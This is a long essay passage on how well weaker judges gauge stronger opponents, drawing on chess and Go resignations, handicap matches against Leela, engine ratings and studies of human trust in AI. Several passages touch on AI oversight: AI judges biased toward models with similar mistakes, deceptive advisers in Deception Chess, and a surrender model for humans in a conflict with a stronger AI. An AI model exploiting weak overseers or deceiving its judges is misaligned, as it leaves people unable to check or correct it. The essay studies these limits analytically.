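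A third of the workers got no feedback. They thought a human teammate would beat them by 0.8 points out of 12, and an AI by 3. The others saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI teammates about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

These workers erred in the opposite direction from the Go professionals. Both groups started from what they believed about machines in general. People expect computers to be good at recalling facts, which was the task the workers were judging, but computers had always been weak at Go. The workers saw only scores, though, so the study shows how people learn from results, not how well they can judge the quality of an answer.

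The workers expected an AI teammate that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, even though human and AI scores varied between topics in nearly the same way. After 16 rounds, they still underestimated how much the AI's ability varied between topics. They also used themselves as a guide to human teammates, lowering their estimate of a teammate when they had found a set hard. They did this much less with an AI.

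The same assumption can make a strong system less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of people predicting how a model or a person would do on one question after seeing how they had answered another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted them on questions they got wrong.

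People also rely on how an answer sounds. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. An observer who can't follow an argument may judge mostly by its length and fluency, which a system can increase without becoming more capable.

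Deception Chess, a series of games begun on the forum LessWrong in 2023, gave weak judges more information. A weak chess player faced a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who were stronger than both. One adviser was honest, and the other two were trying to make the player lose. The player could question all three about their reasons but didn't know which one was honest. This resembles the experiment nobody has run, in which a player consults two engines, except that the advisers differ in honesty rather than strength. The organisers published only a few games, too few to estimate how often a weak player can find the honest adviser.

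Language models have a related weakness as judges. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar two models were by how often they made the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the team controlled for those models' accuracy.

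This problem arises in the earlier example if the marker's mistakes aren't independent of the test-taker's. A marker who has learned the same wrong rule as one student will prefer that student to a better one. Dorner and colleagues showed that shared mistakes like this can reverse the order of two models. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, so a panel of several AI judges may provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

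### Judging weaker players

According to the simulation argument, a stronger player should find it easier to judge a weaker one because she can reproduce his thinking. This seems to be partly true. Everybody in Dunning's logic studies could recognise a very poor test, and the strong grammar students were better at marking than the weak ones.

The strong students' first guesses about their peers were poor because correct answers had come easily to them and they assumed that others had found them too. Across several of Dunning's studies, the best performers overestimated their peers' average score by 26 percent. The top grammar students improved their estimates only after reading the five tests, so they needed evidence about weaker people as well as their own ability.

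Experts can keep this bias for years. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to learn a task, such as using the features of a mobile phone. The experts underestimated the time more than people with moderate experience did. Their estimates were hard to correct, though Hinds tried several methods, including asking them to think about their own early difficulties. They had evidently forgotten what it was like to be a novice.

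Chess engines have the same difficulty predicting what weaker players will do. An engine is far stronger than any human but has never been a human beginner, so its difficulty suggests that strength alone is not enough.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games by players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 up to 1900. The networks were trained to predict the human's next move rather than to find the best one. On new games, Maia predicted the exact move between 46 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the version and the players' level. Each version was most accurate for players near the level it had learned from.

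The team gave the same positions to Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, with its search limited to various depths. It matched the human move about 33 to 41 percent of the time. Limiting the search made Stockfish weaker, but even the shallow versions predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones, so weakening an engine doesn't make it a good model of a beginner.

The gap between 41 and 52 percent is real but modest. Many chess positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, that both Stockfish and a beginner will find. The difference probably comes largely from positions where the human blunders or plays a reasonable but second-best move, and those moves matter most to anyone who wants to exploit a weaker opponent.

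Later systems have improved on Maia but have not changed this conclusion. Maia-2 (Tang and colleagues, 2024) replaces Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that predicted human moves about 56 percent of the time. All of these systems learned from millions of human games. Accuracy cannot reach 100 percent, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player may choose differently on different days.

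The results weaken the simulation argument as it applies to machines. Being stronger at a task helps an agent simulate a weaker one only if the two work in a similar way. A human master may have once thought like a beginner, or can at least imitate one. But Stockfish's search doesn't reproduce a beginner's thinking along the way, because a beginner who overlooks a bishop on the far side of the board isn't running a shallow version of that search.

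A judge's strength alone can help predict when people will make mistakes. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess endings with so few pieces left that computers have worked out the correct result of every move. This let them identify every blunder in these endings with certainty, across a very large collection of human games. They tried to predict blunders from the player's rating, the time left on the clock, and the difficulty of the position.

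The difficulty of a position was by far the best predictor of blunders. A simple measure of difficulty, the share of legal moves that would be blunders, was more informative than knowing who was playing or how much time they had. A computer can calculate that share without any records of human games. But in some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Finding those positions required records of human play, because neither perfect knowledge of the endgame nor a general rule that better players make fewer mistakes could have revealed them.

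Programs can also estimate a player's level from a game. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a neural network on more than a million Lichess games whose players' ratings were known. On new games, its estimates were off by an average of 182 rating points. That is a substantial error, since a player rated 182 points above an opponent should score about 74 percent against them. The estimates are still accurate enough to tell a beginner from a strong club player.

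The network doesn't have to play chess well to do this, because it has learned which moves and pauses go with which ratings. A weak judge with enough labelled examples might therefore recognise strength that it couldn't match. But the method only works within the range of its examples, so a network trained only on human games would have no basis for deciding whether an unfamiliar player was 300 or 1,000 rating points stronger than the world champion.

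### Is it easier to look down than up?

The marking experiments suggest that people judge skill above their own less accurately than skill below it. People could spot a terrible logic test but not a perfect one. In the grammar study, the weak students, who were mostly judging work better than their own, made errors about twice as large as the strong students, who were mostly judging worse work. The agreement model also predicts that a marker who knows 65 percent of the answers will be off by seven points on a perfect test but by almost nothing on a very bad one.

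Kelly and colleagues found that people can also fail to see that they are better than their teammates. Some workers had teammates who scored about three points lower than the average worker. After feedback on 16 sets, the workers still expected these teammates to do about as well as themselves. The feedback had corrected their opinion of their teammates more than of their own ability.

Some of the disagreement disappears if one separates judging a player's skill from predicting his moves. Stockfish can find nearly every mistake in a beginner's game, but it is much worse at predicting which mistake he will make next. It would beat him practically every time while failing to predict most of his moves. A weaker player can likewise expect to lose to Deep Blue without knowing how, which is called Vingean uncertainty.

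The asymmetry is therefore clearest in judgements of quality, and weaker in predictions of behaviour. Accurate prediction seems to depend on having plenty of data about the other side. This could still favour an AI in a contest with people, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including records of people's mistakes, whereas people meeting a new system have seen very little of what it does. But the AI's advantage would come partly from that data, and people could reduce it by studying the system beforehand.

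None of these experiments has measured judgments of higher and lower skill on one scale. Kruger and Dunning reported errors in marks, McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported the share of moves predicted, and Hinds reported minutes. An error of three questions in judging a more skilled person can't be compared with an engine's success in predicting 41 percent of weaker players' moves. Even in the grammar study, different people judged higher and lower skill.

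Chess would allow a proper comparison. Players rated 1000, 1500, 2000 and 2500 could each study anonymous games by players at all four levels and estimate the ratings. Their errors would be in Elo points, so the experimenters could compare a 1500-rated judge's errors about players 500 points above and below him. The same judges could also guess the next move, to test whether people who estimate ratings well also predict moves well. Judging an engine rated 3500 would remain a problem, because every human judge would be rated more than 600 points below it.

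## What resignation in chess and Go shows

Nine of the ten games that AlphaGo and Fan Hui played in October 2015 ended in resignation, according to the match table in Silver's paper. Fan resigned seven times and AlphaGo twice. They counted the score only in the remaining game, which Fan lost by 2.5 points.

If people can tell when a stronger opponent has beaten them, their resignations should show it. Players resign a great many games, and engines can check whether they were right to.

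### What a player concedes to

A player who resigns believes that the position is lost against good play and that this opponent will play well enough to win it.

Suppose a player is losing and her opponent needs 20 more moves to win. If he blunders once in 50 moves, the chance that he blunders at least once before winning is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. If he blunders once in 200 moves, it is about 10 percent. Her chances of saving the game are lower, since she also has to notice the blunder and use it. But she might reasonably play on against the weaker opponent and resign the same position against the stronger one.

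Players usually resign because of their position on the board, and rarely because of a rating alone. Someone facing an opponent rated 800 points higher has an expected score of about 1 percent and can work this out before the game, yet hardly anyone resigns at move one. A player in this situation might play for two hours and resign after losing a rook for nothing. Her chances may have fallen from 1 in 100 at the start to 1 in 10,000 when she resigned, but she was already very likely to lose before the first move.

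She may have had good reasons to play, such as enjoying the game or learning from it. But this means resignations are mainly evidence that people can tell when a contest is already lost, which is one of the four judgements described at the start. They are much weaker evidence that people can tell how strong an opponent is.

### How often lost games are lost

Players win hopeless-looking positions surprisingly often, at least online. Coulombe (2021) took 146,840 Lichess games between players rated within 100 points of each other, leaving out draws, and used Stockfish's evaluations to find the worst position White reached in each game. White won almost 45 percent of the games in which White was never more than a pawn behind, and less than 25 percent after falling a piece behind. After falling behind by a queen or more, White won about one game in eight. Even when Stockfish found a forced checkmate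 against White, White won about one game in 14.

Some of these wins came because Black ran out of time, but the players' level also made a large difference. After being a queen down, White won about 25 percent of games when Black was rated in the 800s but only about 10 percent when Black was rated above 1500, though an engine would give the same evaluation in both cases.

These figures may understate a losing player's chances if she plays on. Coulombe's method counts a game as a loss if she resigned as soon as she lost her queen, although she might have saved it. If a third of the players resigned at once, those who continued would have won about 19 percent of their games instead of 12.5. But players are probably more likely to continue when they still have some threats, so the ones who resigned might not have done as well.

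Amateurs who resign a queen down against other amateurs often give up a real chance. Coulombe's sample stops at a rating of 2300, so it can't show how small the chance would be against a grandmaster, let alone an engine.

### Do people resign sooner to stronger opponents?

Purohit and Srivastava (2026), in *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, report that players resign later to stronger opponents, even though a stronger opponent is less likely to throw away a won game. They started with 1,292,796 slow games that 14,300 players had played on Lichess in 2020. They picked 250 of these players at random and dropped those who had fewer than five games or had never resigned. After some further filtering, 218 players remained.

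Purohit and Srivastava's statistical model estimates the risk that a player resigns at a given point, if he hasn't already. The risk was 23 percent lower when the rating difference between the players was larger, and 13 percent lower when the player's own rating was higher. The engine's evaluation of the last move had an effect of only 5 percent. They conclude that players who are doing badly persevere more against stronger opponents.

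The effect of the rating difference stayed between 23 and 27 percent when the researchers defined resignation differently and added back the games and players they had excluded. The effect of the position was less reliable. In the analysis with the most data, it reversed, and a higher evaluation went with a 46 percent higher risk of resigning. The researchers think this may be because they had converted forced checkmates into enormous numerical scores.

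But the conclusion depends on how the paper calculates the rating difference "between the player and their opponent", and it doesn't state which rating it subtracts from which. If it subtracts the opponent's rating from the player's, a larger difference means a weaker opponent, and the result would be that players resign less often to weaker opponents. That would be unsurprising, since they lose to them less often. The paper is also unclear about the effect of past resignations. According to the abstract, a history of resigning makes resignation more likely, but the main model shows a slightly lower risk. The paper also reports 406,098 games for the 218 players, which would be about five slow games per player per day. The data and scripts are public, so someone could settle these points.

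If the finding is right, it is puzzling, because playing on makes least sense against an opponent who rarely makes mistakes. Purohit and Srivastava suggest that players may want to learn from stronger opponents, or may see resigning as disrespectful. Players might also value a win more against a strong opponent. Rating points wouldn't explain the finding, because in the Elo system the difference in points between winning and losing a game is the same against any opponent. Purohit and Srivastava asked players about their reasons but didn't get the answers they needed.

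### Losing without being able to count

A chess player can see that she has lost her queen, but a Go player may have to estimate the territory on the whole board to find out that she is behind, and a weak player may get the estimate wrong.

In *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes*, Moudřík, Baudiš and Neruda (2015) suggest that many weak players continue lost games to the end because they can't count well enough to know that they have lost, or because they hope for a blunder. Professionals resign readily and may consider it rude to play on. Because of this difference, the researchers included how games end in a program that estimates players' ranks. They didn't test whether poor counting is why weak players play on.

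A study of online Go games gives only slight support to the idea that weak players resign less often than strong ones. The games were played by people of 26 ranks, from near-beginners to strong amateurs. Guessing the average rank for everyone gave a typical error of 7.5 ranks. A program given only how often each player won and lost by resignation or by counting still had a typical error of 6.8 ranks. If weak players resigned far less often than strong ones, this information should have reduced the error more.

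The average margin in counted games was more useful, and reduced the error to 5.1 ranks. Weak players' games may end with larger margins because they play out games they are losing by 60 points, which stronger players would resign, or because their games swing more wildly. The margins therefore don't show whether weak players knew they were losing.

Some players continue a losing game because they can't count the score, and others because they hope for a blunder. Only the first group has misjudged the position. To tell them apart, an observer would need to ask the players to estimate the score.

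### How engines decide when to resign

Engines resign too, and their developers have had to decide how low the estimated chance of winning must fall first. AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance at less than 10 percent. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on KataGo, uses a stricter rule in games that compare two versions of the program. A version resigns only after both have estimated its chance of winning at below 5 percent for five turns in a row.

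DeepMind set the resignation limit for AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, by measuring how often it resigned by mistake. The program played millions of training games against itself, and resigning the clearly lost ones saved computing time. In 10 percent of the games, DeepMind switched resignation off and played them to the end to see how often the side that would have resigned won. The system adjusted the limit automatically to keep these false resignations below 5 percent.

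*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program with a tougher standard, because the program would learn from the wrong result after a false resignation. The program cannot resign in a fifth of its games, and a resignation counts as false if the program would have drawn or won. Before using a resignation limit, it needs at least 100 test cases and 95 percent confidence that no more than 2.5 percent of resignations would be false. By the usual exact calculation, it would need about 120 cases to reach that confidence even if none were false. The observed rate of false resignations still rose above 2.5 percent at times during training.

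Human players have no such routine. When they resign, the game stops, and they can find out whether they were right only by analysing the position later. Chess players can now do this in seconds with an engine. People facing an AI stronger than any other judge could not check a resignation this way.

The engines' error rates also come from games between equally strong sides. AlphaGo's evaluations likewise didn't account for an opponent's rating. If a Go player resigned whenever her real chance of winning was below AlphaGo's 10 percent limit, she would resign before the first move against anyone rated more than about 380 points above her.

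### Kasparov and Nakamura

Two of the most famous mistaken resignations involved opponents with very high reputations. The first was in the second game of the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue. Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move, and grandmasters at the match then found a queen move that would have saved him. According to The Independent, it would have let him either win back a bishop or draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. During the next game, C. J. Tan of the Deep Blue team announced that the machine's analysis gave the same result. The Independent reported that the analysis had taken several minutes.

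Later analysis has made the draw less certain. In *Deep Blue*, a thread on the computer chess forum TalkChess, a contributor cites computer analysis in which White keeps practical chances after the queen move. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls the position only "possibly drawn". But Kasparov's decision to resign wasn't based on finding a flaw in the queen move.

The Independent quotes Kasparov as saying, "It played so brilliantly I didn't think to check it." He later explained that he had expected such a strong machine to rule out perpetual check, so he treated Deep Blue's choice of moves as evidence that there was no draw. The day before, he and his team had taken the odd rook move at the end of the first game as a sign of deep calculation, which probably made him readier to trust the machine.

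The second mistake came in May 2025, when Hikaru Nakamura resigned an online game against Magnus Carlsen after Carlsen played a bishop move that seemed to complete a combination. A rook move would have won the game for Nakamura, according to the organiser's report, *Carlsen Advances After Nakamura Resigns In Winning Position* (2025). The Spectator (2025) says he held his head and resigned after 25 seconds. He had about three minutes left on his clock, according to grandmaster Jonathan Speelman's *Keeping the king upright* (2025).

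Nakamura called his mistake "the Carlsen effect", and Speelman thinks Carlsen's manner played a part. In Speelman's account, Carlsen hadn't noticed the winning reply either, and was shocked when his engine showed it to him after the game. If he had noticed it, he might have hesitated before moving the bishop, and Nakamura might have become suspicious. The Week in Chess (2025) says Carlsen already knew his combination had failed, which would mean he bluffed successfully. Speelman points out that a bluff would have been Carlsen's best choice anyway, since nothing else was going to save him.

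Both players at least partly blamed their trust in the opponent, but they did so after embarrassing mistakes, and people also resign too early without such trust. Speelman, who twice played in the tournaments that choose a challenger for the world title, once resigned a drawn position against Peter Sowray, who held a lower title, because he had misjudged an endgame. The Washington Times (2025) describes a game in which van der Stricht resigned after a rook move that was a blunder, because neither player had noticed the knight capture that refuted it. The Spectator attributes Nakamura's mistake to one overlooked resource.

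Trust is more convincing as a reason why Kasparov and Nakamura stopped looking. A player who misses a defence at first glance will often find it if she searches for another minute, but she is less likely to search if she assumes that her opponent has already looked for one. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how often players resign positions that engines rate as drawn or won against stronger and weaker opponents. If Purohit and Srivastava read their results correctly, ordinary players hold out longer against stronger opponents, and so don't show a Carlsen effect.

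The famous resignations, like the famous matches, can't show how often players resign too early. People hardly notice the opposite mistake, when a player spends another hour on a game that was already lost.

### When it pays to play on

Whether a resignation is sensible depends on what the player stands to gain or lose by continuing. Let p be her chance of winning, V the value to her of a win compared with a loss, and c the cost of continuing. She should play on if

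p × V > c,

and resign if p is below c/V. If a draw is possible, p becomes her expected score.

For example, suppose an amateur would give up 100 minutes of her evening to turn a loss into a win, and finishing the game would take 15 minutes that she wouldn't enjoy. She should play on only if her chance of winning is above 15 percent. By Coulombe's figures, if she is a queen down, that chance is about 25 percent against an opponent rated in the 800s and about 10 percent against one rated above 1500, so she should play on against the first and resign against the second.

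Coulombe recommends resigning after losing a piece, since the player is then more likely to lose than to win. But resigning makes the loss certain, so being more likely to lose isn't enough reason to resign. The player still has just under a 25 percent chance of winning, so the advice is right only if avoiding the rest of the game is worth about a quarter of a win to them, as it may be in a casual game late at night.

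Speelman, who is stricter, thinks an experienced player should sometimes resign even if the opponent would go wrong one time in a million, but should play on as long as she can see any tricks. Resigning may make sense between grandmasters because the losing player's chance of winning can be close enough to zero. He gives beginners different advice because their opponents find it hard to win even from a winning position.

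By the same rule, both famous resignations were mistakes even if the players had been nearly sure of losing. If Kasparov had thought a draw only 5 percent likely, his expected score from playing on would have been 0.025. But half a point mattered a lot in a six-game match, and playing on would have taken little time and energy. Nakamura could have spent two of his three remaining minutes looking for a defence. If he had found none, he could have resigned then with the same result.

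### When defeat costs everything

A chess player who resigns gets the same result as one who is checkmated. In a real conflict, giving up and being defeated may have different consequences, so the rule has to separate them. Let W be the value of winning, L the value of fighting on and losing, and S the value of giving up now. Fighting on is worthwhile if

p > (S + c − L) / (W − L).

In chess, S equals L, and this becomes the earlier rule, with V = W − L.

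Now suppose the winner would take everything from the losing side whether it surrendered or not. S again equals L, but V is enormous:

| Value of winning, compared with the cost of fighting on | Chance of winning below which giving up makes sense |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 times | 0.0001% |

If the cost of fighting stays the same, the limit c/V falls towards zero as the stakes rise, so a side that would otherwise lose everything should fight on against almost any odds. But if a war would destroy half of what the side was trying to save, c/V would be 0.5, and the side would need a better than even chance of winning to justify fighting.

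The limit also stays high if surrender would save something. Suppose winning is worth 100, defeat is worth 0, and fighting on subtracts 5 whatever the outcome. If surrender saves nothing, the side should fight with any chance of winning above 5 percent. If surrender saves something worth 40, that threshold rises to 45 percent. Whether a stronger AI would offer such terms and keep to them depends on bargaining.

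This makes people's behaviour in a serious conflict much harder to interpret than a resignation in chess. When the amateur with the 15 percent limit resigns, she reveals that she puts her chances below 15 percent. People who fought on against an AI with everything at stake might think they had a 40 percent chance of winning, or one in 10,000. They might refuse to concede even if they had judged the AI's strength perfectly. If they did give up, it might be because they were offered good terms.

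Mistakes would also matter far more. A chess program that wrongly resigns one game in 40 still learns mostly from correct results. If people gave up everything with the same error rate, there would be a one in 40 chance that they could have saved themselves.

They probably couldn't reach even that error rate in a conflict with an AI, because it would be new to everyone, whereas chess and Go players have seen thousands of similar positions under rules that never change. People do have some ability to judge unfamiliar contests. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 238 people were given the rules of simple board games, most of them new to the participants, and estimated the likely result before anyone had played. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, people's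 estimates explained 62 percent of the variation in that result.

A model that simulates a handful of games between players who look only one move ahead matched the estimates better, explaining 81 percent of their variation. People seem to have pictured two novices playing. This is a sensible way to judge a game between novices, but it could miss an advantage that only a player who looks much further ahead could use.

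Most of the data on resignation come from games between opponents of similar strength. Against a much stronger opponent, a position may be lost long before the weaker player can see it. By the time Lee resigned the first game in Seoul, DeepMind's team already believed AlphaGo was winning. The delay did not affect his result, because a late resignation counts the same as an early one. In a real conflict, people who recognised defeat that late might have nothing left to bargain with.

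## Measuring the gap by results, handicaps and other machines

People who can't tell a good move from a bad one can still count wins. Master's 60 straight wins showed that it was stronger than the professionals it played, but not how much stronger.

### What a winning streak proves

Suppose a program wins each game against some group of opponents with probability p. Ignoring draws, it wins n games in a row with probability p^n. A tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of p that would produce such a streak less than 5 percent of the time. The lowest value left is

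p = 0.05^(1/n).

For 60 wins this is 0.951, which by the Elo formula means a gap of at least 516 points.

| Straight wins | Lowest expected score not ruled out | Smallest gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.741 | 183 |
| 60 | 0.951 | 516 |
| 100 | 0.970 | 607 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 1,009 |
| 3,000 | 0.999 | 1,200 |

Ten times as many wins would raise the minimum by only about 400 points, and no number of wins would set a maximum. The calculation also treats the games as independent, but Master's opponents all played fast games online and may have lost for some of the same reasons. This makes the minimum of 516 less certain.

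The stronger side's lead is easier to estimate when it drops a few points. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that the grandmaster took 4 points out of 44 from an early version of Leela, an open-source chess engine. Leela's score of 0.91 corresponds to a lead of 400 rating points, though allowing for luck, the true lead was probably between about 300 and 600. This estimate applies only to Leela at that speed and on that computer. Lichess thought Leela would have avoided one blunder with another quarter of a second.

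The published ratings of later AlphaGo versions are much higher than any human's. On DeepMind's chart, the version Lee Sedol played is rated about 3,740, Master about 4,860, and Master's successor, AlphaGo Zero, about 5,190. Lee was rated around 3,500, and the best human only slightly higher. If these figures are right, Lee would win about one game in 2,400 against Master.

Sixty wins are too few to establish a gap of 1,350 points. Most of that gap comes from games between versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind tied the scale to human play using the Seoul match, in which AlphaGo played with a version rated more than 1,000 points below Master.

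### Stones

A handicap makes the results of a lopsided contest informative. If the handicap is set so that each side wins about half the games, 100 games are enough to measure the remaining gap to within about 70 Elo points. The size of the handicap then shows how large the original gap was.

Go players have used handicaps to measure the strength of programs for decades. In November 2015, according to the list of matches on computer-go.info, the professional Lian Xiao played three games against a program called DolBaram, with the handicap changing by one stone after each result. He won giving four stones and five, then lost giving six. These results suggested that a handicap of around five or six stones would make the two even, although one unlucky game could have shifted that estimate.

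The same list shows how the program Zen caught up with professionals. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap in 2012, Kobayashi Koichi with three stones in March 2016, and Cho Hye-yeon with two that July. Later that year, it won one of three games against Cho Chikun without a handicap. The opponents were different and most of these results were single games, but anyone following the handicaps could see that the gap was closing, and faster in 2016 than before.

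Professionals had also guessed how far they were from perfect play. Just after the match in Seoul, Uberdude recalled that professionals used to suggest they should take a three-stone handicap against God, and wondered whether AlphaGo would give them three stones in a few years. He didn't say which professionals or how they arrived at the number.

Modern programs have tested part of this guess. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, and won. Lee Sedol took two stones in two games of his farewell match against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019 and won one of them. Neither program plays perfectly, so a perfect player might be able to give more stones. The results suggest that a human would need more than two stones against perfect play, and they are compatible with three, four or five. If three is close to right, the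 professionals judged the gap well without ever having played such an opponent.

### Missing pieces

In chess, the stronger side gives up pieces instead. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces an ordinary player needs to beat the engine Stockfish. He estimates his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at about 3550, so by the Elo formula he should win one game in 1.3 million without a handicap.

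He lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and won two games out of four when it played without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing one rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and needed roughly 30 more to win one. When it was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about 3 points, a rook 5 and a queen 9. By that count two bishops are only a slightly larger handicap than a rook, which is presumably why titotal was surprised to do so much worse with the extra rook. He explains that a rook spends the opening shut in a corner, so his extra one didn't help until Stockfish had already won back most of its value. With an extra queen, he could trade pieces. He started with 39 points against 30, and after the bishops and knights were traded he had 27 against 18, and Stockfish had far fewer pieces left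 to set traps with.

The number of Elo points a piece is worth also changes with the players' level. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who puts a knight at around 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. Between Kaufman and his students it was worth perhaps 600, and between eight-year-olds perhaps 50, because children lose pieces so often that one more hardly matters. A handicap match can therefore measure a gap quite precisely in knights or rooks but still leave a large error when that gap is converted to Elo points.

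titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can beat superior intelligence, which seems right. But his games measured an engine that assumes perfect replies. A queen down, Stockfish sees that every move loses against perfect play, and has no reason to prefer one that would confuse a person.

Leela's developers have built versions that do prefer such moves. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong humans. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman, who helps run these versions, says that letting Leela search further would have made it play worse, because a deeper search "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless", and it then picks whatever would last longest against another engine. The team limited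 it to 20,000 positions a move when it was missing a knight and 800 when it was missing its queen.

The results were very different from titotal's. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a person needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even against Leela without its queen at blitz, with only a few minutes per player. Blitz favours the machine, but the short time limit probably can't explain why a player rated 1100 could beat one queenless engine nine times in ten while strong club players lose to another.

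Strong players have also taken on Leela with smaller handicaps:

| Human side | Leela's handicap | Speed | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | knight | mostly blitz | 7 out of 10 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | knight | rapid | 3 out of 18 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | knight | mostly blitz | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | knight | blitz | 0.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | knight | blitz | 2 out of 16 |
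| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | rook | blitz | 4.5 out of 14 |
| Players in Jerusalem, 2025 | rook | classical | 9 out of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | queen for a knight | blitz | 20 out of 34 |

All the named players are grandmasters. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings and that Leela switched to the specialised network between their matches. Their scores imply that Leela gained about 280 Elo points at this handicap in nine months. Leela's developers had trained the new network to play a knight down, so Leela may not have improved at ordinary chess at all.

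In the last match in the table, Leela played without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela's operators offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games in a row. Several grandmasters tried, and only Xiong succeeded. Leela often steered games into blocked positions, where its opponents couldn't see how to win without giving material back. Wins against Leela took more than 70 moves on average, although it began every game in a position that a grandmaster would normally resign.

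### Had people guessed the handicaps?

They had mostly expected the human side to do better. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook match, especially by so much. He had lost 14–2 with an extra knight and expected an extra rook to make more of a difference. Like titotal, he may have trusted the usual piece values too much. Kaufman's team now thinks that at the start of a game a missing rook is worth about 4 pawns and a missing knight about 3.

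According to the Leela Chess Zero team, it was obvious for decades that a master given an extra rook could beat an engine at classical speed. At this handicap in Jerusalem, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for a win or a draw. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent. The team estimates that an evenly matched opponent at this handicap would be rated about 2400, so the old assumption was right for the strongest masters but not for most others.

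A forecast before the Liang match also underestimated Leela. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) predicted that the match would probably be close, because an anonymous grandmaster had recently scored 4.5 out of 10. Liang lost by five points.

These mistakes resemble the ones Go professionals made before the match in Seoul. People who thought a grandmaster with an extra knight would beat any engine were right about the engines they had seen. Marcogio9 reports that the engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches at this handicap. But these people hadn't allowed for somebody building an engine specifically to play at a knight handicap.

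Practice against a machine helped people guess its strength, but only up to a point. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had played hundreds of games against Leela before their classical match. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that, with ten minutes a game, he scored 94 percent with an extra queen and 28 percent with an extra rook, and that with an extra knight he won 1 and drew 14 of 77 games. He could hardly have had a better idea of which handicap would make the games even at that speed. But the match gave him an hour a game, and Kaufman called the result hard to predict. Leela did badly on the first day. The team then let it search 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it won the rest of the match by one game.

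Time made a large difference in the rook games as well. Leela performed like a player rated about 2900 against top grandmasters at blitz, and like one rated 2321 in Jerusalem. A tester who ran only one of these matches could be wrong about the other by nearly 600 points. Leela also plays as if its opponent were good enough for an even contest, so when an opening goes badly it often accepts a draw by repetition. Because weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on, Leela's results against weaker players understate its strength.

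### Letting machines rank machines

An engine that is too strong for any human can still get a proper game from another engine. Suppose there are four engines, each rated 400 points above the next, and each plays 100 games against the one below it. Those 300 games would measure the 1,200-point gap between the top and bottom engines to within about 200 points either way. If the top engine played the bottom one directly, it would need about 3,000 straight wins just to show that the gap is at least 1,200 points.

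Manheim notes that, by this ranking, chess engines didn't become wildly better than the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue.

Engines can also grade finished games. In 2006 the computer scientists Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used an engine called Crafty to compare world chess champions of different eras. For each champion, they measured how much lower Crafty scored the moves he played in title matches than its own top choices. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, scored best.

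Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the champions it was judging. In 2008, Guid, Bratko and Aritz Pérez responded by varying how deeply Crafty searched. Players whose scores clearly differed mostly kept their order, even when a shallow search made Crafty much weaker. The researchers concluded that a judge doesn't have to be stronger than the players it ranks.

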